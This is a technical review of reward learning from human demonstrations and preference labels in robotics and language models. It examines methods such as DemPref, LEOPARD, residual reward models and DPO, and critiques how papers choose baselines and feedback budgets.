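A teacher can't give thousands of answers to every new robot. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, reduced the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. For a simulated car, these are its distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and distance to other cars. Their method, DemPref, only has to learn the weights $w$, and it keeps a probability for every possible set of them. After one demonstration $\tau_D$, and with no earlier preference among the weights, the probabilities are

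$$b_0(w) \propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\tau_D)}$$

where $\Phi(\tau_D)$ is the total of each feature along the recording, and $\beta$ is larger for a more reliable demonstrator. Suppose two equally likely sets of weights give the demonstration returns of 50 and 0. With $\beta$ at 0.02, their probabilities become 73% and 27%. The program then chooses a pair of trajectories, asks which is better, and multiplies each probability by the chance that those weights gave to the answer. If the chances were 0.2 and 0.9, the two sets of weights end up at 38% and 62%. A demonstration thus gives the search a direction, and a single clear answer can still reverse it.

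In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions produced weights as accurate as those learned from questions alone after 30 questions for the car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a reaching arm. The set-up mentions only 25 questions per run, so the two larger figures presumably come from longer runs or extrapolation. On the arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, although three still helped compared with none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, and that several poor ones lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

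Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants judged the arm significantly better at the task when it was trained with DemPref. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts of feedback because both had given similar accuracy with a simulated teacher. But the simulated teacher's demonstrations came from an optimiser, whereas many participants struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, so five human demonstrations were probably less useful than the simulation suggested. Nobody trained the arm with questions alone, so the study doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

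*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) improved how DemPref chooses questions. DemPref originally used volume removal, which has the same weakness as entropy selection because it favors questions with unpredictable answers, so even a choice between two identical trajectories gets the best possible score. The paper replaced volume removal with InfoGain, and people found the new questions easier to answer. The extended method also assigns each question a cost and stops asking when no question is expected to be worth its cost.

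Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, but the program can choose better questions after seeing one. The proof assumes that people demonstrate and answer as the model predicts. It is most convincing for a single question, because the program picks each question for its immediate gain, which doesn't guarantee the most informative series. They report that DemPref learned more efficiently in simulation than alternatives, including other orders.

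### One formula for both kinds of feedback

Using demonstrations and preferences at the same time requires a common scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$:

$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

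The function $\psi$ translates a choice into robot behaviour. If someone switches the robot off, for example, the corresponding trajectory is the one where the robot moves as it did until that moment and then stands still. Comparisons and demonstrations need no translation. For a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two segments on the screen, and with $\beta=1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every trajectory the person could have produced, which gives the maximum-entropy formula.

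The sum over all those trajectories is hard to compute. A robot on a grid with four possible moves has about $10^{30}$ action sequences of 50 steps, and a robot with continuous motor torques has infinitely many. Deep inverse reinforcement learning estimates the sum from the agent's recent runs, and older methods use approximations that are accurate near the demonstration.

DemPref's formula leaves out the sum, which can give misleading results unless the sum is about the same for every candidate set of weights. For example, if every possible drive in a simulator covers the same distance, a demonstration is no evidence that the driver values distance, but the formula would still give higher scores to weights that reward it.

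The program may also be wrong about which options the person had. Someone who steers a robot arm from a keyboard may be unable to move it smoothly. If the program assumes they could have, it will infer from their jerky movements that they prefer jerky movement. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any choice made without an explicit list of options.

### How LEOPARD and AILP learn from both at once

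When LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, uses demonstrations alone, it ranks each good demonstration above the agent's runs and any poorer demonstrations. The full version can add failed demonstrations, which rank below the agent's runs, and preference labels, each of which ranks one segment above another. LEOPARD compares only recorded trajectories and segments, so it never needs the set of all possible trajectories.

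The result is a partial ordering, because some pairs of items remain uncompared. For each item that has something below it, LEOPARD calculates the probability of choosing that item from a set containing it and everything below it. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

$$P = \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{k:\,\tau_k<\tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

Each label is a separate ordering of two items and contributes a Bradley-Terry probability to the product, so the method still works when labels contradict each other.

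In an example with $\beta=1$, the reward model predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two ranked good demonstrations, 1 for a run by the agent and 0 for a failed demonstration. The better demonstration beats the other three items with probability 0.644, the other good one beats the two below it with probability 0.665, and the agent's run beats the failure with probability 0.731. The product of these probabilities is 0.313, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 1.16. If the reward model swapped the returns of the weaker good demonstration and the agent's run, the loss would rise to 1.97. LEOPARD also penalises abrupt changes in reward between steps, since smoother rewards are easier for the agent to learn from.

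LEOPARD's loss requires each demonstration to have a higher predicted return than the agent's runs. A simpler formula might require only that a choice from all the trajectories fall on some good demonstration. If two demonstrations had predicted returns of 10 and 0 and the agent's current behaviour had 5, the probability of choosing a demonstration would be 0.993 and the loss almost zero, even though the agent would prefer its current behaviour to the weaker demonstration. The agent could then stay stuck if it had to pass through something like that demonstration to reach the better one. LEOPARD's loss in this case is about 5.0. More generally, if any pair is in the wrong order, one factor in the product is at most one half, so the ordering loss is at least 0.693. A lower value guarantees that the reward model agrees with all the feedback.

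AILP (adversarial imitation learning with preferences; Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2022) also learns from both demonstrations and preferences. It adds a loss for preference labels to adversarial imitation, so the reward depends on both the labels and the contrast between the expert's behaviour and the agent's. The published version also starts with exploration that needs no labels and selects uncertain pairs for the teacher to label. Brown and colleagues mention two narrower joint methods. One, from 2021, works only with linear rewards in small tabular tasks, and the other, from 2023, relies on properties specific to robot arms.

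### LEOPARD against its baselines

Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with AILP and with deep inverse reinforcement learning followed by preference learning. They used four tasks from Gymnasium, a standard library of simulated environments, with 16 seeds per method. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and the simulated teacher sometimes made mistakes, mostly on close pairs.

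A method that used one kind of feedback received the full budget for that kind, while a method that used both received half of each budget. The table gives final true returns, and each baseline's return is the best from several reward-model training lengths.

| Method and feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
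| LEOPARD, demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Deep IRL then preferences, both | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Deep IRL, demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| AILP, both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| AILP, demonstrations | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |

With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD beat both baselines on every task by a wide margin, but the experiment gives little reason to think that mixing feedback was better than collecting only demonstrations. LEOPARD scored higher with demonstrations alone on Lunar Lander, by about 1.9 standard errors, and on Ant. It scored higher with the mixture on the other two tasks. On every task except Lunar Lander, the difference was smaller than its standard error.

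Failed demonstrations didn't help consistently either. Adding them to the good ones gave the highest score on Cliff Walking, 883, but lowered the score on HalfCheetah from 5,020 to 2,870. (The paper's text credits the Cliff Walking win to a mixture of all the feedback types, which scored only 514 according to its own table.)

Surprisingly, the sequence scored lower on all four tasks than deep inverse reinforcement learning did with the full set of demonstrations and no preferences. Its score on Cliff Walking would be even worse if Brown and colleagues had not excluded 7 of the 16 runs as outliers. They suggest that later training on preferences can make a reward model forget what it learned from demonstrations. But the sequence also used only half as many demonstrations, which may have been too few for deep inverse reinforcement learning. Running deep inverse reinforcement learning on that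 half without preferences would show which explanation is right.

AILP's low scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because Brown and colleagues kept only its loss functions and dropped the initial exploration and the selection of uncertain pairs. They argue that the comparison is fair because LEOPARD could use both additions too, and they left them out of both methods. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare losses, but it doesn't show how LEOPARD would perform against AILP as published.

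The training schedule may matter more. Every method alternated between training the reward model and training the agent only eight times, and on HalfCheetah the agent trained for more than 200,000 steps per round. Orsini and colleagues describe adversarial imitation as alternating continually between discriminator and policy updates. A discriminator that stays fixed for 200,000 steps gives the agent plenty of time to exploit its errors. Rerunning AILP with the same total number of agent training steps but many more rounds would test this.

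Brown and colleagues also chose the budgets by testing LEOPARD. They looked for an amount of each kind of feedback with which LEOPARD did moderately well, because every method fails with too little feedback and succeeds with too much. The reasoning is sound, but a budget that suits LEOPARD may be too small for another method. A baseline that needed twice as much feedback could look useless, when a larger budget would show it only a little behind. Ibarz and colleagues' four label budgets are more informative because they show the budget at which each set-up starts to work.

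### Four runs that a combined method needs

At a minimum, a fair test needs a run with preferences only, one with demonstrations only, one that uses both in sequence, and one that uses both jointly. All four should have the same policy learner and the same amount of practice.

A preferences-only run is needed to tell whether the demonstrations were worth recording. In the DemPref user study, for instance, 20 questions and no demonstration might have done just as well. Researchers should also run the method on demonstrations alone, to check whether it needs the preference labels. If Brown and colleagues had reported only the mixed-feedback results, LEOPARD's wins on Lunar Lander and Ant would look like evidence for combining the two kinds of feedback, although demonstrations alone scored higher there.

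The budget for these single-source runs depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the combined method uses 10 demonstrations and 500 labels. A run with the same 10 demonstrations and no labels shows whether the labels add anything. If 10 demonstrations take about as much effort to collect as 500 labels, a run with 20 demonstrations could show whether collecting more demonstrations would have been a better use of the labeling effort. Ibarz and colleagues made the first kind of comparison and Brown and colleagues made the second, so their findings about combining feedback answer different questions.

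A joint method should be compared with training on the demonstrations first and then on the preference labels. Practitioners can already do this, so the comparison shows whether a new joint method is needed. Ideally, both use the same loss. In the LEOPARD experiment, the sequential baseline also treated demonstrations differently from LEOPARD and couldn't use their ranking. Training with LEOPARD's loss on the ranked demonstrations first and then on the labels would isolate the effect of learning from both at once.

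Without the joint run, poor results from using the two kinds of feedback in sequence can look like a problem with the feedback itself. On Private Eye, adding preferences to an agent that had started from demonstrations made it perform much worse than imitation. This drop disappeared when Ibarz and colleagues also trained the reward model on the demonstrations, using automatic labels.

The combined method and its baseline have to use the same policy learner, because the learner can change the result as much as the feedback does. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, an off-policy algorithm, where Christiano and colleagues had used the on-policy A3C. With preferences alone, DQN scored about 1,600 on Enduro and A3C scored 0. On Beamrider, DQN scored 3,000 and A3C 10,000, although A3C had fewer labels in both games. If Ibarz and colleagues had used the older A3C scores instead of running a preferences-only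 baseline with DQN, demonstrations would have seemed to help greatly on Enduro, where their combined agent scored 1,200, and to hurt on Beamrider, where it scored 4,100. Compared with the DQN baseline, demonstrations did harm on Enduro and made no significant difference on Beamrider.

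## What are the baselines when learning starts from a pre-trained model?

Data from earlier tasks can replace some of the labels a new task would otherwise need. For instance, a reward model that has learned the value of reaching for a window handle may need only a few labels to judge attempts to open a door. Measuring that benefit requires two more baselines, one that uses the pre-trained model with no new feedback and one that learns from scratch with the same new labels.

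Suppose a pre-trained reward model leads to 90% success after 100 labels on a new task. If it already led to 85% without any labels, the labels added only five points. If a learner trained from scratch reaches 88% with the same 100 labels, the pre-training added only two points.

### Meta-learning from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten Meta-World tasks so that it would adapt quickly to others. They used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a general procedure for finding good starting weights. For each earlier task $i$, MAML copies the current starting weights $\psi$, improves the copy with one gradient step on that task's labels $D_i$, and measures the copy's loss. It then changes the starting weights to reduce the sum of those losses:

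$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

$L$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. If half the earlier tasks reward moving left and half reward moving right, ordinary pre-training produces a model that favors neither direction. MAML may also produce a model that favors neither, but one small step is then enough to make it clearly favor either one.

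On a new task, the agent learns much as in PEBBLE. Each time the teacher adds labels, the reward model returns to its starting weights and adapts again to all the labels so far. The budgets ran from 200 labels for closing a window or a door to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, a twentieth of what the original PEBBLE experiments used. The method solved almost all of the six test tasks nearly every time, and it matched the final performance of an agent trained on the true reward on all but button pressing.

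PEBBLE, the from-scratch baseline, learned no useful policy with the same reduced budgets. A second baseline, Init, started from the pre-trained weights but never reset to them. It generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. Hejna and Sadigh didn't include a baseline that used the pre-trained reward model with no new labels. Halving the budget made little difference on three of the six tasks. We don't know how few labels those tasks needed, and the missing baseline would have helped show whether they needed any.

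"Few-shot" describes only the learning on the new task. Pre-training used far more labels, with 6,000 for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million in total. All were computed from the tasks' built-in rewards. At four seconds per label, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to supply them. Most of the pre-training recordings also came from expert policies.

The earlier tasks can also be very close to the new one. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75. About 100 labels were enough, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. But averaging the rewards for the two neighbouring speeds would already have favoured any speed between them.

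Pre-training can also hinder learning. When a person supplied 100 labels for closing a door, PEBBLE made real progress because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. The pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that pre-training constrained the reward model too much here, and expect learning from scratch to do better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

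### A rough reward plus a learned correction

Earlier knowledge may also come as a rough reward function. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a function fixed and use preference labels to learn a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r^0$ is the prior reward and $r'$ is the correction, or residual. Suppose the prior gives segment A a total reward of 2 and segment B a total of 3, but the teacher prefers A. Without the residual, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 0.269. If the learned residual adds 1 to A's total and subtracts 1 from B's, the probability rises to 0.731.

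Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior. The first was a simple formula written by hand, such as the negative distance between gripper and object, the second was code written by the language model GPT-5, and the third was a reward that AIRL had learned from 50 demonstrations. For the second, they kept the best of five programs. If they chose it by success at the task, that prior had already benefited from the true reward.

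With ten seeds on each of eight tasks, all three versions beat PEBBLE at the same label budget (5,000 labels for a Meta-World run of 500,000 steps). PEBBLE had no prior, so this comparison shows that prior knowledge helps, but not that a residual is the best way to use it. A button-pressing experiment tests this more directly. Fine-tuning the AIRL reward on preference labels stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a residual reached 100%. The fine-tuning baseline is a version of the usual sequence of demonstrations first and preferences second.

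This paper does include a run with no new feedback. Agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, so the labels were necessary. More surprisingly, the method also worked with a random prior, and it still reached 100% success when the researchers reversed the sign of the handwritten prior. So with thousands of labels, a good prior mainly made learning faster.

It's odd that a reversed prior did no lasting harm. The researchers scale each prior to a standard deviation of 1, but the residual has to stay between −1 and 1, so it can't reverse the order of two steps whose prior rewards differ by more than 2. Presumably few of the steps that mattered were that far apart.

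The prior helped more when labels were scarce or wrong. With 500 labels, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with a handwritten or GPT-5 prior stayed at 85% or more. When the simulated teacher got 10% of its answers wrong on button pressing, Meta-Reward-Net succeeded 16.0% of the time, compared with 98.8% with a handwritten prior. With 15% wrong, the success rates were 2.3% and 46.0%.

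Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers label 400 pairs of segments for a window-opening task, and their method again learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the labelling screen showed each segment's cumulative reward above its animation. The volunteers were told to treat the reward only as a rough guide, but seeing it made them more like a simulated teacher than ordinary users would be.

### Transferring preferences without new labels

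In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without labels on the new task. There were usually two or three source tasks, and people labelled 100 pairs of segments on each. The program uses these labels to train a reward model and an encoder that turns each pair into a short vector describing how its two segments differ.

On the new task, the agent starts with the transferred reward model and trains with PEBBLE's algorithm. The program encodes unlabelled pairs from the agent's own behaviour and matches them to labelled source pairs by optimal transport, as VOTP does within a single task. Each unlabelled pair gets the label with the most matching weight as its pseudo-label. If 60% of the weight comes from source pairs whose first segment won, 30% from pairs whose second segment won and 10% from ties, the pseudo-label is a win for the first segment, with a confidence of 0.6. The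 program multiplies this confidence by a factor that shrinks as the pair looks less like the source data. If the pair is about as familiar as the average source pair, the factor is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so the pseudo-label gets a weight of 0.22 in the loss.

The matching compares only the distances within each set of pairs, and swapping the two segments in every pair should leave those distances roughly unchanged. A matching that reversed every label could therefore fit about as well as the right one. Wang and colleagues report that most pseudo-labels were accurate, so such reversals evidently aren't common.

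The PrefO2O paper tested the method on eight target tasks with five seeds. PrefO2O beat every other transfer method, and it matched or exceeded agents trained on the true reward or on perfect preference labels. The paper attributes its performance against those agents to the head start from the transferred reward model. On a real robot arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that also needs no new labels, succeeded in 2 and 1 trials, respectively.

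The meta-learning method of Hejna and Sadigh was one of the weaker baselines and did poorly even with 100 human labels on the target task. But it had at most 300 source labels to learn from, while the original work used 1.5 million. Wang and colleagues put the original figure at roughly ten thousand, which is far too low. The comparison is fair for a team with 300 source labels, but it is weak evidence about how meta-learning performs with plenty of earlier data.

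The ablations also do not include a test of the transferred reward model alone, without pseudo-labels. When the researchers removed the reward model and kept the pseudo-labels, learning was slower at first but caught up on several tasks. Without the missing test, we can't tell how much the pseudo-labels add to a reward model that may already be good enough.

A from-scratch learner could also be given extra labels on the target task, as many as pre-training used on the source tasks. If a team has only one new task, 300 labels on that task may be worth more than 300 spread across three others. If it has ten new tasks, the same 300 source labels work out to only 30 per new task, and transfer looks much more attractive.

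### What if there is no earlier data?

Nabail and colleagues object to methods of this kind in the paper that introduced UBP2, arguing that it is more realistic to test label efficiency without earlier recordings, a pre-trained reward model or a pre-trained model of the environment. Learning to close a window prepares a model well for closing a door, but a team with an unusual machine may have no comparable task to learn from. Wang and colleagues concede that transfer is still an open problem when the new task requires kinds of behaviour absent from the source tasks.

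Still, a team that has useful recordings would be foolish to throw them away, and from-scratch results will overstate how many labels it needs. Mohamed Nabail and Nicholas Rhinehart co-wrote both UBP2 and the residual reward paper, so they don't reject prior knowledge in general. It makes sense to report the two settings separately.

Tests with poorly matched earlier data would also help. The residual reward experiments include one such test, which uses a reversed prior. PrefO2O includes a milder one, which uses a single source task. Many of these single-source runs came close to the results with several sources, but performance depended on which source the researchers chose.

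### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Because it was trained on general data, it can judge a robot task without earlier recordings of robots doing similar tasks. The usual baseline is RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang, Zhanyi Sun and colleagues published in 2024. It shows the model two images and a description of the goal, asks for an analysis, and then asks which image is closer to the goal. It then trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the answers. Someone still has to write the goal description, but nobody has to label the images.

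In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked whether such a model should rank several images at once. Their reward model learns from a ranking through the Plackett-Luce formula, which, like LEOPARD's loss, treats the ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item.

If the predicted rewards of three ranked images are 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 0.665 and the second 0.731, so the ranking has a probability of 0.486, their product. An alternative is to split the ranking into its three pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each. The product of the three pair probabilities is 0.471, so the two losses are nearly equal in this case.

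The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller and trained each agent for 100,000 steps, with five seeds. Every method received four comparisons or rankings in each of 182 rounds. The table gives final success rates in per cent.

| Method | Model calls | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 728 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Ranking split into pairs, 4 images | 728 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
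| Single pairs | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F | 1,456 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| True reward | 0 | 86 | 100 | 88 |

There is no good evidence here that rankings work better than pairs. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive on each task, but choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours the new method. They also compared the two ranking losses for each combination of task and ranking size, making nine comparisons. Only one difference had a p-value below 0.05, and it was far from significant after correction for multiple tests. If there were no real differences, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

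The true-reward run is more informative. On the drawer, agents trained on the model's labels did as well as agents trained on the true reward, so better labels would probably not have helped. On the door, the best method reached 54%, compared with 100% for the true reward. The labels may have been wrong or too few. Having a simulated teacher label the same images would have shown which.

Katkuri and colleagues also cut the budget to one ranking of three images per round, or 182 model calls. Average success on the drawer task fell to 49%, with individual seeds ranging from 0% to 85%. They note that the difference from the pairwise methods wasn't statistically significant, but with only five seeds and a drop of about 40 points, that isn't evidence that the smaller budget is sufficient.

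The three tasks also suit the labeller. The researchers chose tasks whose completion is easy to see, moved the camera closer to the object and made the robot transparent in the images. The models they tried were sensitive to camera position and did poorly at grasping. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies on a task that only required the arm to reach a target.

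Wang and colleagues compared PrefO2O with RL-VLM-F, which used the older GPT-4o. They report that RL-VLM-F's labels were less accurate than PrefO2O's, and that RL-VLM-F's accuracy collapsed when the source tasks involved a different robot. But RL-VLM-F labels images of the target task and doesn't use the source tasks, so changing the source robot shouldn't affect it. Until someone explains that drop, the comparison across robots is weak evidence against vision-language labellers.

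Other researchers train general-purpose reward models that score a robot video from a description of the task. RoboReward, released in 2026 by Tony Lee and colleagues, includes such models and a benchmark built from recordings of real robots. Most available recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. None of the general vision-language models they tested did well on every task, and their own models beat much larger ones on short tasks. Anyone who collects preference labels for a common household task now needs a ready-made reward model as a baseline, since it might make the labels unnecessary.

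### The reference points for language models

For a language model, a demonstration is a written answer to a prompt, and a preference label marks which of two answers is better. The baseline with no new feedback is the existing model with a well-written prompt. A slightly stronger baseline adds a few demonstrations to the prompt without training the model, and with ten demonstrations it can be hard to outperform.

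Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning for text. It trains the model to reproduce the demonstrated answers one word or word fragment at a time, and is the baseline that uses only demonstrations.

The classic way to use preferences is to train a Bradley-Terry reward model on whole answers, then improve the language model with reinforcement learning. The objective contains a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned one:

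$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and KL measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with $\beta=0.5$ the better one has a probability of 88%. A smaller $\beta$ would raise this probability, but would also make the model more likely to exploit mistakes in the reward.

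DPO (direct preference optimisation; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turns this relation around. Since the best policy reveals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, DPO can train the policy directly on preference labels, as CPL does without a reference model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO replaces each answer's reward with

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

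If training has made answer A about 150 times more likely than it was under the reference model and answer B about 150 times less likely, then with $\beta=0.1$ the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 0.731. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, so it takes little compute to run as a baseline. In its standard form, DPO learns only from the labelled pairs, whereas a reward model can score new answers that the policy generates during training, so a new method that beats DPO may still lose to the older approach of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning.

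A prompted judge is a language model that compares two answers according to written instructions, so it needs no preference labels for training. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also tended to favour answers for their length or position, and researchers usually run each comparison twice with the order swapped to correct for position. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels should predict held-out human labels better than the judge does. If it doesn't, those labels would have been more useful for checking the judge.

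*Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares ways to split a fixed annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and training on preferences, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning alone did best with fewer than about 1,000 annotated examples. With larger budgets, a mixture did best, and the best share of preferences grew with the budget. Preference training without any demonstrations did badly on mathematics, but first spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations largely fixed this. Ibarz and colleagues found a similar pattern in hard video games, where preferences were of little use until demonstrations had produced behaviour worth comparing.

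The results in *Balancing the Budget* assume that prompts are already available and engineering costs are equal, and they leave out general-purpose conversational preference data. A team that can download such data may need fewer labels of its own. A stronger starting model might also need fewer demonstrations before preferences become useful, so the best split between demonstrations and preferences for a small model may be wrong for a large one.

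Some methods learn from demonstrations and preferences in a single stage. ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds a preference term to the supervised loss, so the model learns to write the preferred answer and avoid the rejected one at the same time. AIHF (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model and a policy on both kinds of data together. Its reported gains over the usual separate stages are largest when preference data is limited. As in robotics, the natural baseline is supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training on the same data.

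Researchers often evaluate the reward model without training a policy. RewardBench 2, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above three worse ones. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and a separate part tests whether the model gives equally good answers similar scores. Random guessing scores 25% on the four-answer questions. This format is harder than choosing between two answers, because a reward model that scores the good answer above each worse one 80% of the time would rank it first only 51% of the time if its errors were independent. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

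Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 predicted performance well when the reward model only had to pick the best of several answers. The scores predicted performance after reinforcement learning less well, because it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. The benchmark doesn't control how many labels a reward model was trained on. To support a claim about label efficiency, researchers would have to train the competing reward models from the same starting network with the same number of labels, and include as a baseline that same network prompted to judge the answers.

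## How can a demonstration be weighed against a preference?

Recording a demonstration can take minutes and require a skilled operator, while the people in Christiano and colleagues' study answered a comparison in three to five seconds. Anyone who compares a demonstration-based method with a preference-based one therefore assumes, explicitly or not, how many preferences are equivalent to one demonstration. Counting items treats one demonstration as equivalent to one preference. When LEOPARD used both kinds of data, Brown and colleagues gave it half of each budget, which keeps the total effort equal only if the two full budgets take the same effort to collect.

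### Units and exchange rates

Most papers count feedback items, the easiest unit to count. Kharyal and colleagues note that a comparison counts twice as much as a rating if the unit is trajectories viewed. But it is unclear how many views a demonstration should count as, since a person produces it instead of watching it. Minutes of human time can measure both kinds of feedback. Monetary cost also reflects who does the work and what equipment they need. Information measures how much the feedback reduces uncertainty about the reward, regardless of the time or money spent.

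Suppose a comparison takes 5 seconds and a demonstration takes 2 minutes, so one demonstration takes as long as 24 comparisons. Suppose also that the operator who records demonstrations earns $60 an hour, the person who answers comparisons earns $15 an hour, and three methods reach the same success rate with different feedback.

| Method and feedback | Items | Clips watched | Human minutes | Money |
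|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 demonstrations | 10 | 0 | 20.0 | $20.00 |
| B: 200 comparisons | 200 | 400 | 16.7 | $4.17 |
| C: 4 demonstrations, 60 comparisons | 64 | 120 | 13.0 | $9.25 |

Method A needs the fewest feedback items, method B's feedback costs the least money, and method C's takes the fewest minutes. Researchers could therefore truthfully claim that any of the three needs the least feedback, depending on which measure they use.

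A break-even rate is more useful here than a single verdict because readers can use it to choose a method based on their own time and budget. Method A takes less time or money than B whenever one demonstration takes less than 20 comparisons do. A team that can record a demonstration in 90 seconds would choose A to save time.

The exchange rate can also be higher when the budget covers only a few demonstrations, because the time spent on training is divided among them. If the operator first spends 30 minutes learning to steer the robot, ten demonstrations take 5 minutes each, including their share of the training, which is as long as 60 comparisons. With 100 demonstrations, the training adds only 18 seconds to each, and the rate falls to about 28 comparisons per demonstration.

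### At most one bit per comparison

Measuring information might seem to avoid these arguments about cost. For a comparison, the upper limit is easy to calculate. If the learner expects the teacher to prefer the first segment with probability $p$, the entropy of the answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This entropy is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 1 bit. InfoGain is this entropy minus a quantity that can't be negative, so the answer provides at most 1 bit about the reward. If the teacher can also answer "equal", there are three possible answers and the limit rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

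Identifying the correct reward among 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, and only when it splits the remaining candidates in half, so the learner needs at least ten comparisons. Most comparisons provide less. An answer the learner could predict with 95% confidence provides at most 0.29 bits. If the teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the limit falls to 0.53 bits per comparison, and the learner needs at least 19.

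A demonstration can contain much more information than a preference, which provides at most one bit. A recording of 50 moves on a grid, with four possible directions for each move, could contain up to 100 bits. But most of those bits may have nothing to do with the reward. If only ten equally likely rewards are left, a demonstration can provide at most 3.3 bits about which is right. And once a robot has set off towards a cup, another 20 moves in the same direction add very little. We therefore can't use the 100-to-1 ratio of the two limits to weigh a demonstration against a preference.

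### Six kinds of feedback in equal numbers

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Four were comparisons, demonstrations, ratings from 1 to 10, and corrections, which are improved versions of a segment. The other two were descriptions, which give the average true reward for a group of similar state-action pairs, and descriptive preferences, which rank two such groups. Each kind had the same number of items, either 10,000 segments of 50 steps or 10,000 groups. The ten environments were six simulated bodies that run, walk or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

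To train a reward model on demonstrations, Metz and colleagues paired them with segments of random behaviour and labelled the demonstrations as preferred. In their tests, this worked better than pairing the demonstrations with other imperfect behaviour. But it reduces 50 expert actions to one side of a binary choice, and the choice is easy because an expert scores higher than random movement under almost any sensible reward. The experiment therefore tests demonstrations as a source of preference pairs, and a method such as GAIL might learn more from the same recordings.

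With perfect feedback, some kinds of feedback led to policies as good as the expert's in three environments. On Swimmer and Ant, the learned rewards did much worse than the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons.

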